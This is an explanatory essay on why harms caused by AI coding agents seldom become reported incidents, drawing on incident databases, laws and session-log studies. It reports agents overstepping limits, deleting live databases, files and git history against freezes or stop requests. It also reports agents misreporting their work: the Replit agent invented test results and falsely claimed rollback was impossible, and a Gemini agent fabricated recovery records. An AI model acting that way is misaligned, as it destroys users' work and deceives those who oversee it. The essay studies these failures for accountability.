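# Why most harms from coding agents never become reported incidents

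## Coding agents, their failures and where these are recorded

A coding agent is an AI system that takes on a whole programming task for a developer, such as fixing a bug or updating a library, and edits files and runs commands itself to complete it. Earlier coding assistants, such as the first version of GitHub Copilot in 2021, suggested lines or blocks of code inside an editor, and the developer chose what to keep. Examples of coding agents include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Replit's Agent. They spread quickly in 2025. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 15 to 20% of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted them to some extent.

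Coding agents have deleted files, broken the build process that turns source code into a working program, leaked secret keys and changed systems that customers were using. A few of these failures became news, but nobody has published a count of the rest.

### How a coding agent works

The language model in an agent only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, turns that text into action. Robbes and colleagues describe this process as a loop with four steps. The harness first sends the model the task description. It then searches the model's reply for tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to read a file, change one or run a command. It executes those calls, in some cases after asking the user for permission. Finally, it adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's reply indicates that the task is complete.

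If a developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests, the agent may run the tests, read the error messages, look for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. A longer task can take dozens of actions, each chosen based on the previous result.

Many of these actions are shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system. A single command can install a package or delete a folder with everything in it, and a file deleted this way normally skips the recycle bin. Unless something restricts them, the commands run under the developer's account with the developer's privileges. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." So if the developer's machine holds a working password for the company's customer database, the agent's commands may also reach that database.

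In Claude Code's manual mode, a permission prompt serves as a safeguard: the user must approve each file edit or shell command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic took the figure as a sign that many users click through without reading. On 14 August 2026, it began replacing the prompt by default on most of its plans with a classifier, a second model that reviews most actions and blocks the ones it rates as risky. The typical user of these tools therefore does not read and approve every command.

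Other protections work whether or not anyone is watching. Version control, usually a program called git, saves successive states of a project so that a developer can return to an earlier one, but it does not protect work that nobody has saved to it. A backup is a separate copy of files or data, preferably somewhere the agent cannot reach. A sandbox limits what a command can do once it is allowed to run. In Codex, the sandbox determines which files a command may modify and whether it may use the network, according to OpenAI's manual page *Sandbox*.

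Harnesses also keep their own snapshots, but these cannot undo every change. Claude Code copies a file before editing it and can restore the copy. According to Anthropic's glossary, rewinding undoes a shell command's changes to a file only if the agent had already used its editing tools on that file in the same conversation. Snapshots also cannot reverse actions on a remote database.

### One deletion, four endings

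Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent issues a command to delete a folder of survey data that the developer still needs. The action potential, meaning what an agent's action could reasonably have led to when it ran, is the permanent loss of the data. The actual outcome depends on things that have little to do with the agent.

The sandbox may block the command because the folder is outside its boundary. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused damage but did not. The developer may or may not notice the error message.

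In other cases, the agent's destructive command succeeds, and the developer restores last night's backup and takes the afternoon to re-enter the morning's data. This is absorbed harm, meaning that a precaution or repair work kept the damage from lasting, but the user still lost something, such as time. By evening the project looks as it did before, and no file shows that the developer lost an afternoon.

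In a worse version there is no backup and the data are lost. Realized harm is damage that is documented to have followed, so the loss counts only if somebody documents it. Whether it is also an incident depends on the stated criteria of a particular database, law or study. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), for instance, reserves the word for actual harm and classes potential harm as a "hazard". If the developer is embarrassed and tells no one, the event may meet every criterion in the OECD's paper and still leave no trace outside one person's memory and one laptop.

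In the last version, the loss is the same, but the developer writes about it on a public forum. That makes it a reported incident, recorded where people outside the affected team can find it.

### Where a failure can leave a public trace

The fullest account of a failure is usually the session log, the record of a whole session between developer and agent. Claude Code writes every message, command and result to a plain text file on the developer's computer. The vendor's servers also receive what the model reads. Neither copy is public, so outsiders learn of a failure only if someone chooses to tell them.

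Affected users can most easily report a coding agent's failure on a developer forum such as Reddit or Hacker News, or on the social network X. They generally write the post from memory and a few screenshots, and nobody checks it first. On a vendor's issue tracker, a public list of bug reports and requests, users need to provide a little more information. They describe what happened and often add the software version and the commands, and the vendor's staff may answer, label or close the report. Prisma, which sells database tools and so has an interest in such stories, links in a blog post to one report in Anthropic's tracker on GitHub, about an agent whose response to a warning deleted 87 database tables.

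Three other collections rely mostly on published reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, accepts submissions from anyone and encourages people to submit when in doubt. Its editors then write the entry from published reports, after checking, among other things, that the harm is "more than ordinary friction". AIAAC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository whose volunteer editors work largely from press coverage and other public documents. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated and is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor therefore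 can't detect a failure that no journalist has covered.

Regulators have so far been the least important source of records on coding agents' failures. When a law requires notice of an incident, the company responsible writes it from its own records, and the notice need not be public. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the United States should combine such mandatory reports with voluntary ones and reports from citizens.

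A failure can pass through several of these places in turn, and a case from July 2025 went through nearly the whole chain.

### The Replit case

Jason Lemkin is a technology investor and the founder of SaaStr, a large community for people who run software companies. In the summer of 2025 he was building an app with Replit, a service where users describe what they want in ordinary language and an agent writes the program. This practice is called "vibe coding". TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates the start of his daily posts on X to 13 July, the fourth day of the experiment. The posts were mostly enthusiastic at first, but by 17 July he was complaining that the agent covered up bugs with invented data and false test results.

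Lemkin had by then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Programming teams can enforce a freeze by withdrawing the right to make changes, but Lemkin's relied on instructions to the agent. An instruction file in the project forbade changes without explicit permission, and SaaStr reported eleven warnings in capital letters. It also found that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible" within Replit's architecture. This is because an instruction in the agent's loop is just more text for the model to process, and it does not remove any of the commands available to the agent.

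According to Lemkin's posts, some database queries came back empty on 17 July and the agent ran a command, "npm run db:push", that wiped the database. This deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* noted that Replit then used a single database for preview, testing and production (the live version of a system, with its real data). A mistake made while building the app therefore directly affected the live records. SaaStr wrote that it had never imagined such an arrangement.

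When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced the lines that later made headlines, about a "catastrophic error in judgment" and having "panicked". They are poor evidence of why the command ran, because the model generated them afterwards in reply to an angry user. The agent also told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that all versions of the database had been destroyed. This mattered more in practice, because a user who believed it might have given the data up for lost. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduced his post of 18 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, described rollback as covering database changes, and the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documents.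 Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing better now, he "would have challenged that" claim.

Masad replied publicly on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable and should never be possible". He apologised, gave a refund and, NDTV reported, promised a postmortem to determine what had gone wrong. Replit had already begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. It also announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without risk to their code.

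The data were real, but Lemkin conceded that the app was a demo. Heise online put the loss at about 100 hours of work, but TechTarget and SaaStr give roughly that figure for the whole project, so it is doubtful that all of that work was lost once the rollback had succeeded. This was absorbed harm, in the vocabulary above, because Lemkin's persistence and a recovery feature kept the damage from lasting, though the incident took up his time and caused him stress.

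The official-looking records make the event look worse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which has a named human editor and is based on five press articles, refers to "significant data loss", although it also mentions that the false claim about rollback delayed recovery. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, includes an explanation, marked as AI-generated, that gives "permanent data loss" as a ground for classing the event as an incident. The loss was not permanent, and Lemkin had announced the successful rollback on X on 18 July, before most of the press coverage appeared.

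The case became famous even though the data was recovered, probably because of who it happened to. Lemkin was well known among people who buy coding agents and was already posting about the experiment every day, so when the database vanished he had an audience, and journalists had a running story and screenshots to quote. The agent's confession and the public response from Replit's chief executive also helped. In the same month, Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. The AI Incident Database lists one report for that case and five for Replit's.

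Most developers have no such audience, and few of their failures will probably ever reach a database, a regulator or the press. Official definitions leave many of them out, users prevent or repair much of the damage, and some harm goes unnoticed or gets blamed on the user. Developers also tell failures as jokes, while vendors and employers often gain from silence. Anecdotes from forums and issue trackers supply only part of the evidence needed to show that most harms go unreported. A serious objection to that claim is that repaired damage, as in the case of Lemkin's database, may not be a harm worth reporting at all.

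## What official definitions count as an incident

The OECD has the broadest official definition of an AI incident, under which a developer's lost folder can count. The narrowest definitions are in state laws in California and New York, which mainly cover deaths and billion-dollar losses. Those of the AI Incident Database and the European Union's AI Act fall in between. Only the state laws and the AI Act require anyone to report incidents, and as of December 2026 they hardly apply to coding agents.

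### Definitions that oblige nobody to report

The OECD settled on its definition of an AI incident in 2024 after comparing more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, and offered it as a draft that governments could adapt. It defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or "harm to property, communities or the environment". The inclusion of property matters most for coding agents because the OECD's notes count financial harm as harm to property and set no minimum amount.

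Harm to property must be serious to count as a "serious AI incident", and the OECD lets each country decide what "serious" means. An AI hazard, which includes near misses, is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". According to the notes, small incidents can also add up to a serious one.

The AI Incident Database's current rules, dated 1 October 2026, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property ..." in which an AI system played a part. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors need a source that describes it but not proof that everything happened as described. The harm must also be one that probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the AI system, and the consequence must go "beyond ordinary inconvenience".

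Some fairly mild events count as incidents, such as a faulty court filing that somebody later corrected or an account suspended without good reason. An outage does not count merely because thousands of users complained about it. Model errors that stay inside testing or private drafts normally don't count either, and much of a coding agent's work resembles a private draft. If the agent writes code that breaks the project on a developer's laptop and the developer throws the code away, there is no incident to record in the database.

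An event counts as near harm only if the AI system started a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm and something independent of the system stopped it. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count. In the rules' example, a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power has caused near harm, but a robot that detects its abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually falls outside the definition. By the same logic, a deletion command that the agent's own sandbox blocks would not normally qualify, but one that a colleague interrupts might. As vendors improve their safeguards, the number of qualifying events should therefore fall even if models issue destructive commands as often as before, which makes it harder to use the database to track agents' behaviour over time.

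### Who must report under the laws

The EU's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, defines a "serious incident" as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to at least one of four results (text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These are death or serious harm to a person's health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, and "serious harm to property or the environment". The definition does not mention near misses.

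The main reporting duty in the EU AI Act, Article 73, applies to high-risk AI systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance for companies that make or use such systems on how to meet this duty. The Act treats systems as high-risk only if they have certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or are safety parts of regulated products. A general-purpose coding agent is not on the list. The obligations for high-risk systems will not start until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for those covered by existing product legislation, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

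A separate duty in Article 55 comes closer to covering coding agents. Since August 2025, it has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. Anthropic and OpenAI make both a coding agent and the model inside it, so a sufficiently serious failure of Claude Code or Codex could plausibly fall under this duty. According to Orrick, the July amendments also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems whose provider built the underlying model. This arrangement does not cover vendors that build their agents on another company's model. A developer who suffers a loss while using an agent for a private hobby project has no obligations as a user under the Act.

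California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) "that results in death or bodily injury"
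- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few specified things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". An agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop might count as evading control, but any property damage would still have to exceed one billion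 dollars. The clause on deception covers deception of the company that developed the model, so it would not apply to the Replit agent's false claim about rollback, which misled a customer.

Only a "frontier developer" has to report, meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has 15 days from discovering the incident to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public may also send reports, but the office does not have to review them. The filings are exempt from the state's public records law, so an outsider could not look one up. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027.

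New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version had a longer list of reportable events. According to the National Law Review's summary, these included a "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and unauthorised use of a frontier model. Those events are closer to what goes wrong with coding agents, but the final text dropped them.

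### Five cases

Four cases show which harms official definitions count as incidents. In the mildest, an agent deletes a branch (a separate line of work in version control), and the developer restores it from the copy on a remote server. In another, an agent wipes a user's home directory, which holds their personal files and has no backup. A third agent publishes an API key, a secret string that gives access to a paid service, but nobody is known to have misused it. A fourth does its task so badly that the developer spends an afternoon undoing the changes.

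In the remaining case, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's article, explains that the agent was rebuilding a testing environment while repairing software that analyses old stock-options data. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The deletion also made the project's git history unrecoverable, and Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

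No authority has ruled on any of these cases, so the verdicts below are interpretations of the definitions' wording. For the EU and the two states, they cover only whether the event fits the definition, regardless of who would have to report it.

| Case | OECD: "AI incident" | AI Incident Database: "incident" | EU: "serious incident" | California and New York: "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
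| Deleted branch, restored from the remote copy | No, a hazard: "could plausibly lead to" | Doubtful: perhaps "near harm", perhaps "ordinary inconvenience" | No: "serious" | No: "catastrophic" |
| Home directory lost for good | Yes: "property" | Yes: "property" | Possibly: "serious" | No: "one billion dollars" |
| 48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds | Yes, if the account is true: "property" | Yes: "alleged" | Possibly: "serious" | No: "one billion dollars" |
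| API key leaked, no known misuse | No, a hazard: "could plausibly lead to" | No, an "issue": harm "yet to occur or be detected" | No: "leads to" | No: "harm" |
| Afternoon spent undoing the agent's work | Arguably: "harm", with no minimum | No: "ordinary inconvenience" | No: "serious" | No: "catastrophic" |

The state laws exclude all five cases by a wide margin. SC Media UK called the loss of the 48,000 files "catastrophic", but the damage would have reached California's threshold only if the files were worth an average of more than $20,000 each. The EU's definition might cover the two permanent losses, depending on what a regulator considers serious. A freelancer's only copy of three years' work would be more likely to qualify than a folder of downloads.

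The deleted branch is the hardest case to classify under the AI Incident Database's rules. The user's remote copy is independent of the agent, so it is the sort of outside factor that the near-harm rule requires. If the agent's own harness had restored the branch from a snapshot, the event would not have qualified, because the safeguard would have been built in. But an editor could reasonably decide that a branch missing for five minutes never put anyone close to real harm.

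How the leaked key is classified depends on what people know. If a thief has been using it for a month, harm has already occurred, but the event will look like a hazard until someone checks the bill. If the key exposed customers' personal data, data-protection law might also require a notice, but the regulator would receive it as a data breach and might never learn that an AI system was involved.

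Read strictly, the OECD's definition covers even a developer's lost afternoon, because the developer's time costs money and the definition has no lower limit, though the drafters probably didn't intend this. Still, the two definitions that carry no duty to report are broad enough to include permanent losses of the kind that coding agents cause. High thresholds can explain why regulators hold few if any records of such losses, but not why a lost home directory is missing from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's monitor. The sources that these two collections draw on explain more of that absence.

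### What gets into the AI Incident Database

In early September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *LLM-integrated code assistants* page linked to six entries, including the Replit case, based on 21 reports in total. The list is incomplete, since it omits the database's entry on the Gemini CLI deletion of July 2025.

Entry 1671 has four reports. Matt Shumer, an AI investor and startup founder, said that an OpenAI agent deleted most of the files in his home directory on 10 July 2026 before he stopped the process. He had asked for a cleanup while using Codex in a mode that gives the agent a great deal of autonomy. A second agent, meant to review the work, reportedly got a variable's value wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything in it.

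Entry 1672, dated three days later, also has four reports and involves the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software engineer Bruno Lemos had asked for sample data for testing on a local machine. The agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that deleted everything in the users table and the data that depended on it. The project's listed address for its test database led to the live one. According to both entries, OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards.

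Entry 1676, which has three reports, concerns Claude Code, which reportedly reset a live database during work with Prisma's tools. The entry identifies the user only by a Reddit name, which is evidence against the idea that only well-known people get into the incident database. Entry 1673 has just two reports and concerns a Gemini agent that reportedly took a web portal offline and fabricated records of the recovery. The remaining entry, 1661, has three reports and concerns deliberate misuse. A criminal linked to the Aurora ransomware group reportedly used Cursor's agent to help break into several organisations, and researchers discovered it.

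The affected user was the first public source in the Shumer and Lemos cases, and the same seems to be true of entry 1676. An entry's number of reports is a poor guide to how well established the event is, because the database counts any attached source document as a report, and four articles may all be based on one person's post. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted more than 3,000 reports for just over 750 incidents, or about four each, so the coding-agent entries have a fairly typical number.

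Editors may use a first-hand social media post only if it is the sole direct evidence and they can preserve or corroborate it. Such posts rank last among the sources they prefer, behind official documents, independent reporting and specialised or local outlets. The developer's Reddit post about the 48,000-file deletion no longer exists, so an editor who wanted to record the event today would have to depend on TechRadar's report. SC Media UK also published a summary, but it adds no other first-hand account.

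The OECD's monitor depends on the press even more heavily, which can distort its counts as well as its coverage. In March 2026 news outlets wrote about a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that had collected nearly 700 cases of chatbots and agents disregarding instructions, some involving deleted files. The monitor recorded the study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm*. Its software labelled fourteen of the fifteen articles as describing an incident and the other as describing a hazard, on the grounds that nobody had reported direct harm, although that article was about the same study. One entry can therefore stand for a single deleted database or for hundreds of separate events.

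The AI Incident Database's guide for editors acknowledges that, as a result, the database is likely to overrepresent prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting, and to underrepresent harm inside private organisations. Most professional software development takes place inside such organisations.

### Should the thresholds be lower?

One practical reason for high thresholds is that somebody has to read the reports. If every lost afternoon of work had to be reported, California's Office of Emergency Services would soon receive more reports than its staff could handle, and one about a truly dangerous event might go unread. The AI Incident Database partly addresses this problem because it can treat a new event as a "variant" of a known one when the system, causes and harm are much the same. A regulator could likewise record a thousand similar deletions as one problem,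 with a count of how often it happened.

Noise is harder to deal with. The database's editors are told not to let "every software defect or inconvenience" become an incident. That is sensible, because a count of trivial failures would mostly measure how many people use the tools. Severity grades such as the OECD's would help, but someone has to assign them. The monitor gave one study two labels, which suggests that assigning them is hard to automate reliably.

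The burden on small companies seems to me a weaker argument for a high threshold than it first appears.

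## Harm that users prevent or repair themselves

A developer whose coding agent deletes a folder, and who gets it back within an hour, may well believe that nothing happened. Lower reporting thresholds would bring in few extra reports from people who believe this. Such cases are absorbed harm, and most of them probably never reach a forum, let alone an incident database.

Harm is absorbed when three conditions hold: an agent's action caused damage or was about to, something the user set up or did kept the damage from lasting, and this took some of the user's time, money or attention. A blocked command therefore counts only if the user's own precaution blocked it. If a sandbox that the vendor switches on by default stops a deletion and the user never notices, that is a near miss but not absorbed harm.

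### Blocking, undoing and correcting

Users can prevent damage by confining the agent to a sandbox, refusing it permission or interrupting it. In one example from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a change to a README, the text file that introduces a project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

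SWE-chat is a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to log publicly. The developers often interrupt the agent just as it has finished a plan and is about to carry it out. The tool call that ends the planning stage makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

Interrupting an agent takes seconds, but the user has to be watching closely enough to catch the problem in time. Sandboxes and backups take more effort, and users have to set them up in advance and maintain them even when nothing goes wrong. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer reported that Cursor's agent had deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. A member of the FreeBSD forum later listed their own precautions: a sandbox limited to one project, three remote backups and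 three local copies, one of them on a USB drive. Another member pointed out that such precautions are much easier for a folder of code than for a big database that every transaction passes through. When such a precaution works, the session log contains at most a refusal or an error message, and the project is unchanged.

Users usually undo damage by restoring an earlier state from git or a backup. They have to find out what is missing, fetch the right copy and redo any work newer than that copy. The Stack reports that in the Replit case, Jason Lemkin rolled back the damage by hand within a couple of hours. A successful repair removes most of the evidence, and what remains is usually in a session log that outsiders never see.

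The remaining form is correction in conversation, where the user tells the agent what it got wrong and the agent tries again. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who asked why a slide was showing in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slide proportions to 4:3. The developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape, so the change had to be undone. This kind of repair takes a message or two and some patience. It also leaves the clearest trace, because the complaint is in the session log, so researchers who work from logs see far more of it than of silent restores from a backup.

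### How much harm the session logs contain

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Developers had published 14,789 of these on GitHub after recording them with SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents as text files inside the project. The SpecStory sessions span September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 sessions came from an early release of SWE-chat. Across both sources, about 12,200 sessions took place in a code editor and the rest at the command line, where developers tend to hand over larger tasks.

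The researchers looked for "misalignment", which they define as a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer objects. The agent may have ignored an instruction or misunderstood what the developer wanted. Odd behavior that the developer did not complain about does not count.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, read each session as a whole, because a complaint in turn eight may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn three. It recorded every episode it found, with quotations from the session. When the researchers checked 100 of these records by hand, they found two recurring mistakes. The model sometimes flagged behaviour that had not bothered the developer, and it sometimes recorded the agent as failing to do something that may have happened outside the chat. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 check whether the quotations in each record supported its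 claims, which left 16,118 of the 29,896 records. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining records and accepted 93% as genuine. They also rated how completely the method had captured the episodes in 30 sessions, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2.

GPT-5.4 also labelled each surviving episode by type, cause, damage and resolution. The commonest type, in 38% of episodes, was the violation of an explicit instruction. In 27% the agent misread the developer's intent and in 23% it misreported its own work, for instance by announcing success too early (an episode can have more than one label). The damage was mostly slight:

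| Outcome | Share of 16,118 episodes |
|---|---|
| No damage, and the developer did not act on the agent's output | 0.08% |
| Cost in effort and trust only | 90.50% |
| Damage to code or systems, easily reversed | 8.44% |
| Damage to code or systems, hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Outcome not visible in the log | 0.91% |

Most of the eleven serious episodes involved an agent that went beyond what the developer had authorised. One agent finalised a software release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's git history and deleted uncommitted work. In a third case, the developer wanted help with passwordless login, and the agent repeatedly changed the configuration of the service that stored the user accounts. According to the developer, this destroyed existing user data, and the next round of changes would have deleted the accounts again. Five of the eleven episodes,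 but only about 3% of the easily reversed cases, damaged something outside the project, such as a live service, where version control is of little help.

These shares are less precise than their decimals suggest. Severity was the hardest to label. GPT-5.4 matched the experts' label in 64 of 100 test cases, and the two experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time before discussing their differences. The researchers also repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, which separated wasted effort from easily reversed damage differently. For damage that was hard to reverse, they report only that the share stayed below 2% with either model, so it could be well above 0.07%. Such damage is rare in these logs with either model, but the count of eleven is not reliable.

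"Easily reversed" describes how hard a repair would be, and the logs seldom show whether anyone carried it out. Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) contain a visible resolution. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back; in 5.52%, the developer took over; and in 2.99%, the agent corrected itself unprompted. The first figure partly reflects the method, so it is not strong evidence that agents rarely notice their own mistakes. An episode needed a visible objection to enter the data, so errors that agents fixed before anybody complained would usually be missing.

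Tang and colleagues conclude that "developers absorb misalignment costs in real time", before the problems spread into the project or the systems around it. They warn against taking the low rate of damage as proof that the agents are safe, because it depends on people checking the work. They doubt that this checking can continue as developers delegate longer tasks and leave agents running in the background. In the command-line sessions, 7.82% of the damage reached systems outside the project, compared with 1.60% in the editor sessions. The two groups also used different agents and used them for different purposes, so looser supervision may not explain the whole gap.

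This reading fits the easily reversed damage well. It is harder to assess for the 90.50%, because a log does not show what would have happened if the developer had been less careful. In one episode, the agent said a feature was complete, with ten out of ten tasks done, but the developer tried it and got an error about a missing database column. The episode was recorded as lost effort and trust. If the developer had not tested the feature, customers might have found the error instead. In another episode, the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls, when the developer had probably wanted a "next page" button. It is hard to see what serious harm the developer prevented in that case.

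The count leaves out silent repairs because the method looks for users' objections. It misses a developer who deletes the bad code in the editor or restores a file from git without comment. Tang and colleagues excluded such cases by design and note that the gap is uneven. People tend to object when an agent breaks a rule they have stated, but many will fix a small coding error themselves. SWE-chat has a similar gap because its logs become public only along with a commit, a saved set of changes to the project. If the user throws away everything the agent did, the session may never enter the collection. Baumann and colleagues calculated that their sessions' average success score of 73.2 out of 100 would drop to 65.9 if one session in ten had been abandoned with a score of zero, and to 51.2 if three in ten had. The actual share of abandoned sessions is unknown.

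Correction is routine in the September 2026 release of SWE-chat. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or pushed back after 50.2% of prompts. Across all agents, only 59.4% of the code they wrote ended up in a commit, and users decided not to keep most of the rest.

Neither figure is a rate of harm. Baumann and colleagues count a change of mind as pushback, as when a user decides on second thought to skip the tests, and discarded code may have been a draft that served its purpose. The small model that did the labelling matched human experts' judgement of whether there was any pushback on 79 of 100 test prompts. Tang and colleagues used some of the same sessions, so the two studies are not independent. Both cover developers who chose to publish their logs, so private company projects are largely absent. Still, if users object to about half of what the agent does, they are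 unlikely to think any one objection is worth reporting to somebody outside.

### What the same action could have done

Low damage figures could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that their users are well prepared. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to record both the damage an action could have caused and the damage it did cause. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) does this for 30 episodes from public GitHub issues: 14 about Claude Code, 12 about Codex and 4 about Gemini CLI.

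Yan first wrote a short description of the agent's action alone and used it to rate the action potential, from a limited local change to an irreversible one. Yan then coded the realized harm. The order matters because a good outcome can make a reckless command look reasonable. Yan admits that this safeguard is imperfect, since Yan had already read the whole issue and knew the outcome.

The two ratings differ widely in one of the Gemini CLI cases. A developer wrote "deny" rules to stop the agent from deleting git branches or running other dangerous commands. According to *Policy engine*, a page in Gemini CLI's documentation, the tool automatically blocks any command that matches such a rule. The developer checked the tool's list of rules, which showed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch on the developer's machine on two occasions. A Gemini CLI contributor reproduced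 the fault and found that the tool loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands.

The developer recovered the branch from the remote copy. Yan rated the realized harm as material local damage but rated the action potential much higher, at the level of leaked credentials and changes to outside services, because deleting a local branch destroys any work not yet pushed to the remote copy. If the developer had not pushed for a week, the same command would have destroyed a week's work.

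Of the 30 episodes, 13 had an action potential in the top two of Yan's four levels, while only 5 ended in documented harm that was significant, critical or irreversible. Precautions and quick repairs probably explain some of that gap, but it can't all be credited to them, because the two ratings use different scales and the harm in three episodes is unknown. Yan also chose the cases for their detail, coded them alone and skipped a planned check of the coding's consistency, so the numbers describe only these episodes and are not general rates. Yan's argument for keeping the two ratings separate, that "low harm can reflect a strong downstream safeguard rather than a safe action", does not depend on these numbers.

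Safeguards of this kind also fail. In one of Yan's cases, a Claude Code user's safety rules did not load when the agent edited files through shell commands, and one such edit put an invisible faulty character into a text file. The user committed and backed up the file without noticing, so restoring the backup later brought the fault back.

Corrections can also go wrong. A Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a git command to reverse its changes without checking whether this would also wipe out unsaved work. In another case, Claude Code tried and failed to move some folders, then deleted the originals, even though it had used a reversible move to the trash earlier in the same session. The user lost five project folders and had no backup. Among the reports that described the repair, Yan usually rated the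 work involved as moderate or worse.

### Why people keep their repairs to themselves

The developer with the deny rules did report the deletion, and had good reason to, because a control had not worked as documented and the project's programmers could fix it. A developer who has recovered the files after an agent merely chose a bad command has less to gain from reporting it.

Research on hospitals suggests that people commonly behave this way at work. For *Why Hospitals Don’t Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) spent 239 hours observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which they had picked for their reputation for excellent nursing. They recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors. The other 166 were what they call problems, where something such as missing supplies or information kept a nurse from carrying out a task. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what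 was needed to continue caring for the patient, without telling anyone or looking into the cause.

A night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit, including several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit was now short, and the people responsible for supplying linen didn't learn about the shortage.

The nurses were hardworking, and most of those observed for a full shift stayed on afterwards without pay to finish their work. But they had little time to spare, and most of those interviewed enjoyed working around obstacles on their own. Seventy percent believed their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions themselves, and asking for help could look like incompetence. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at these quick fixes, which suggests that the people best able to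 explain a problem may also find it easiest to work around.

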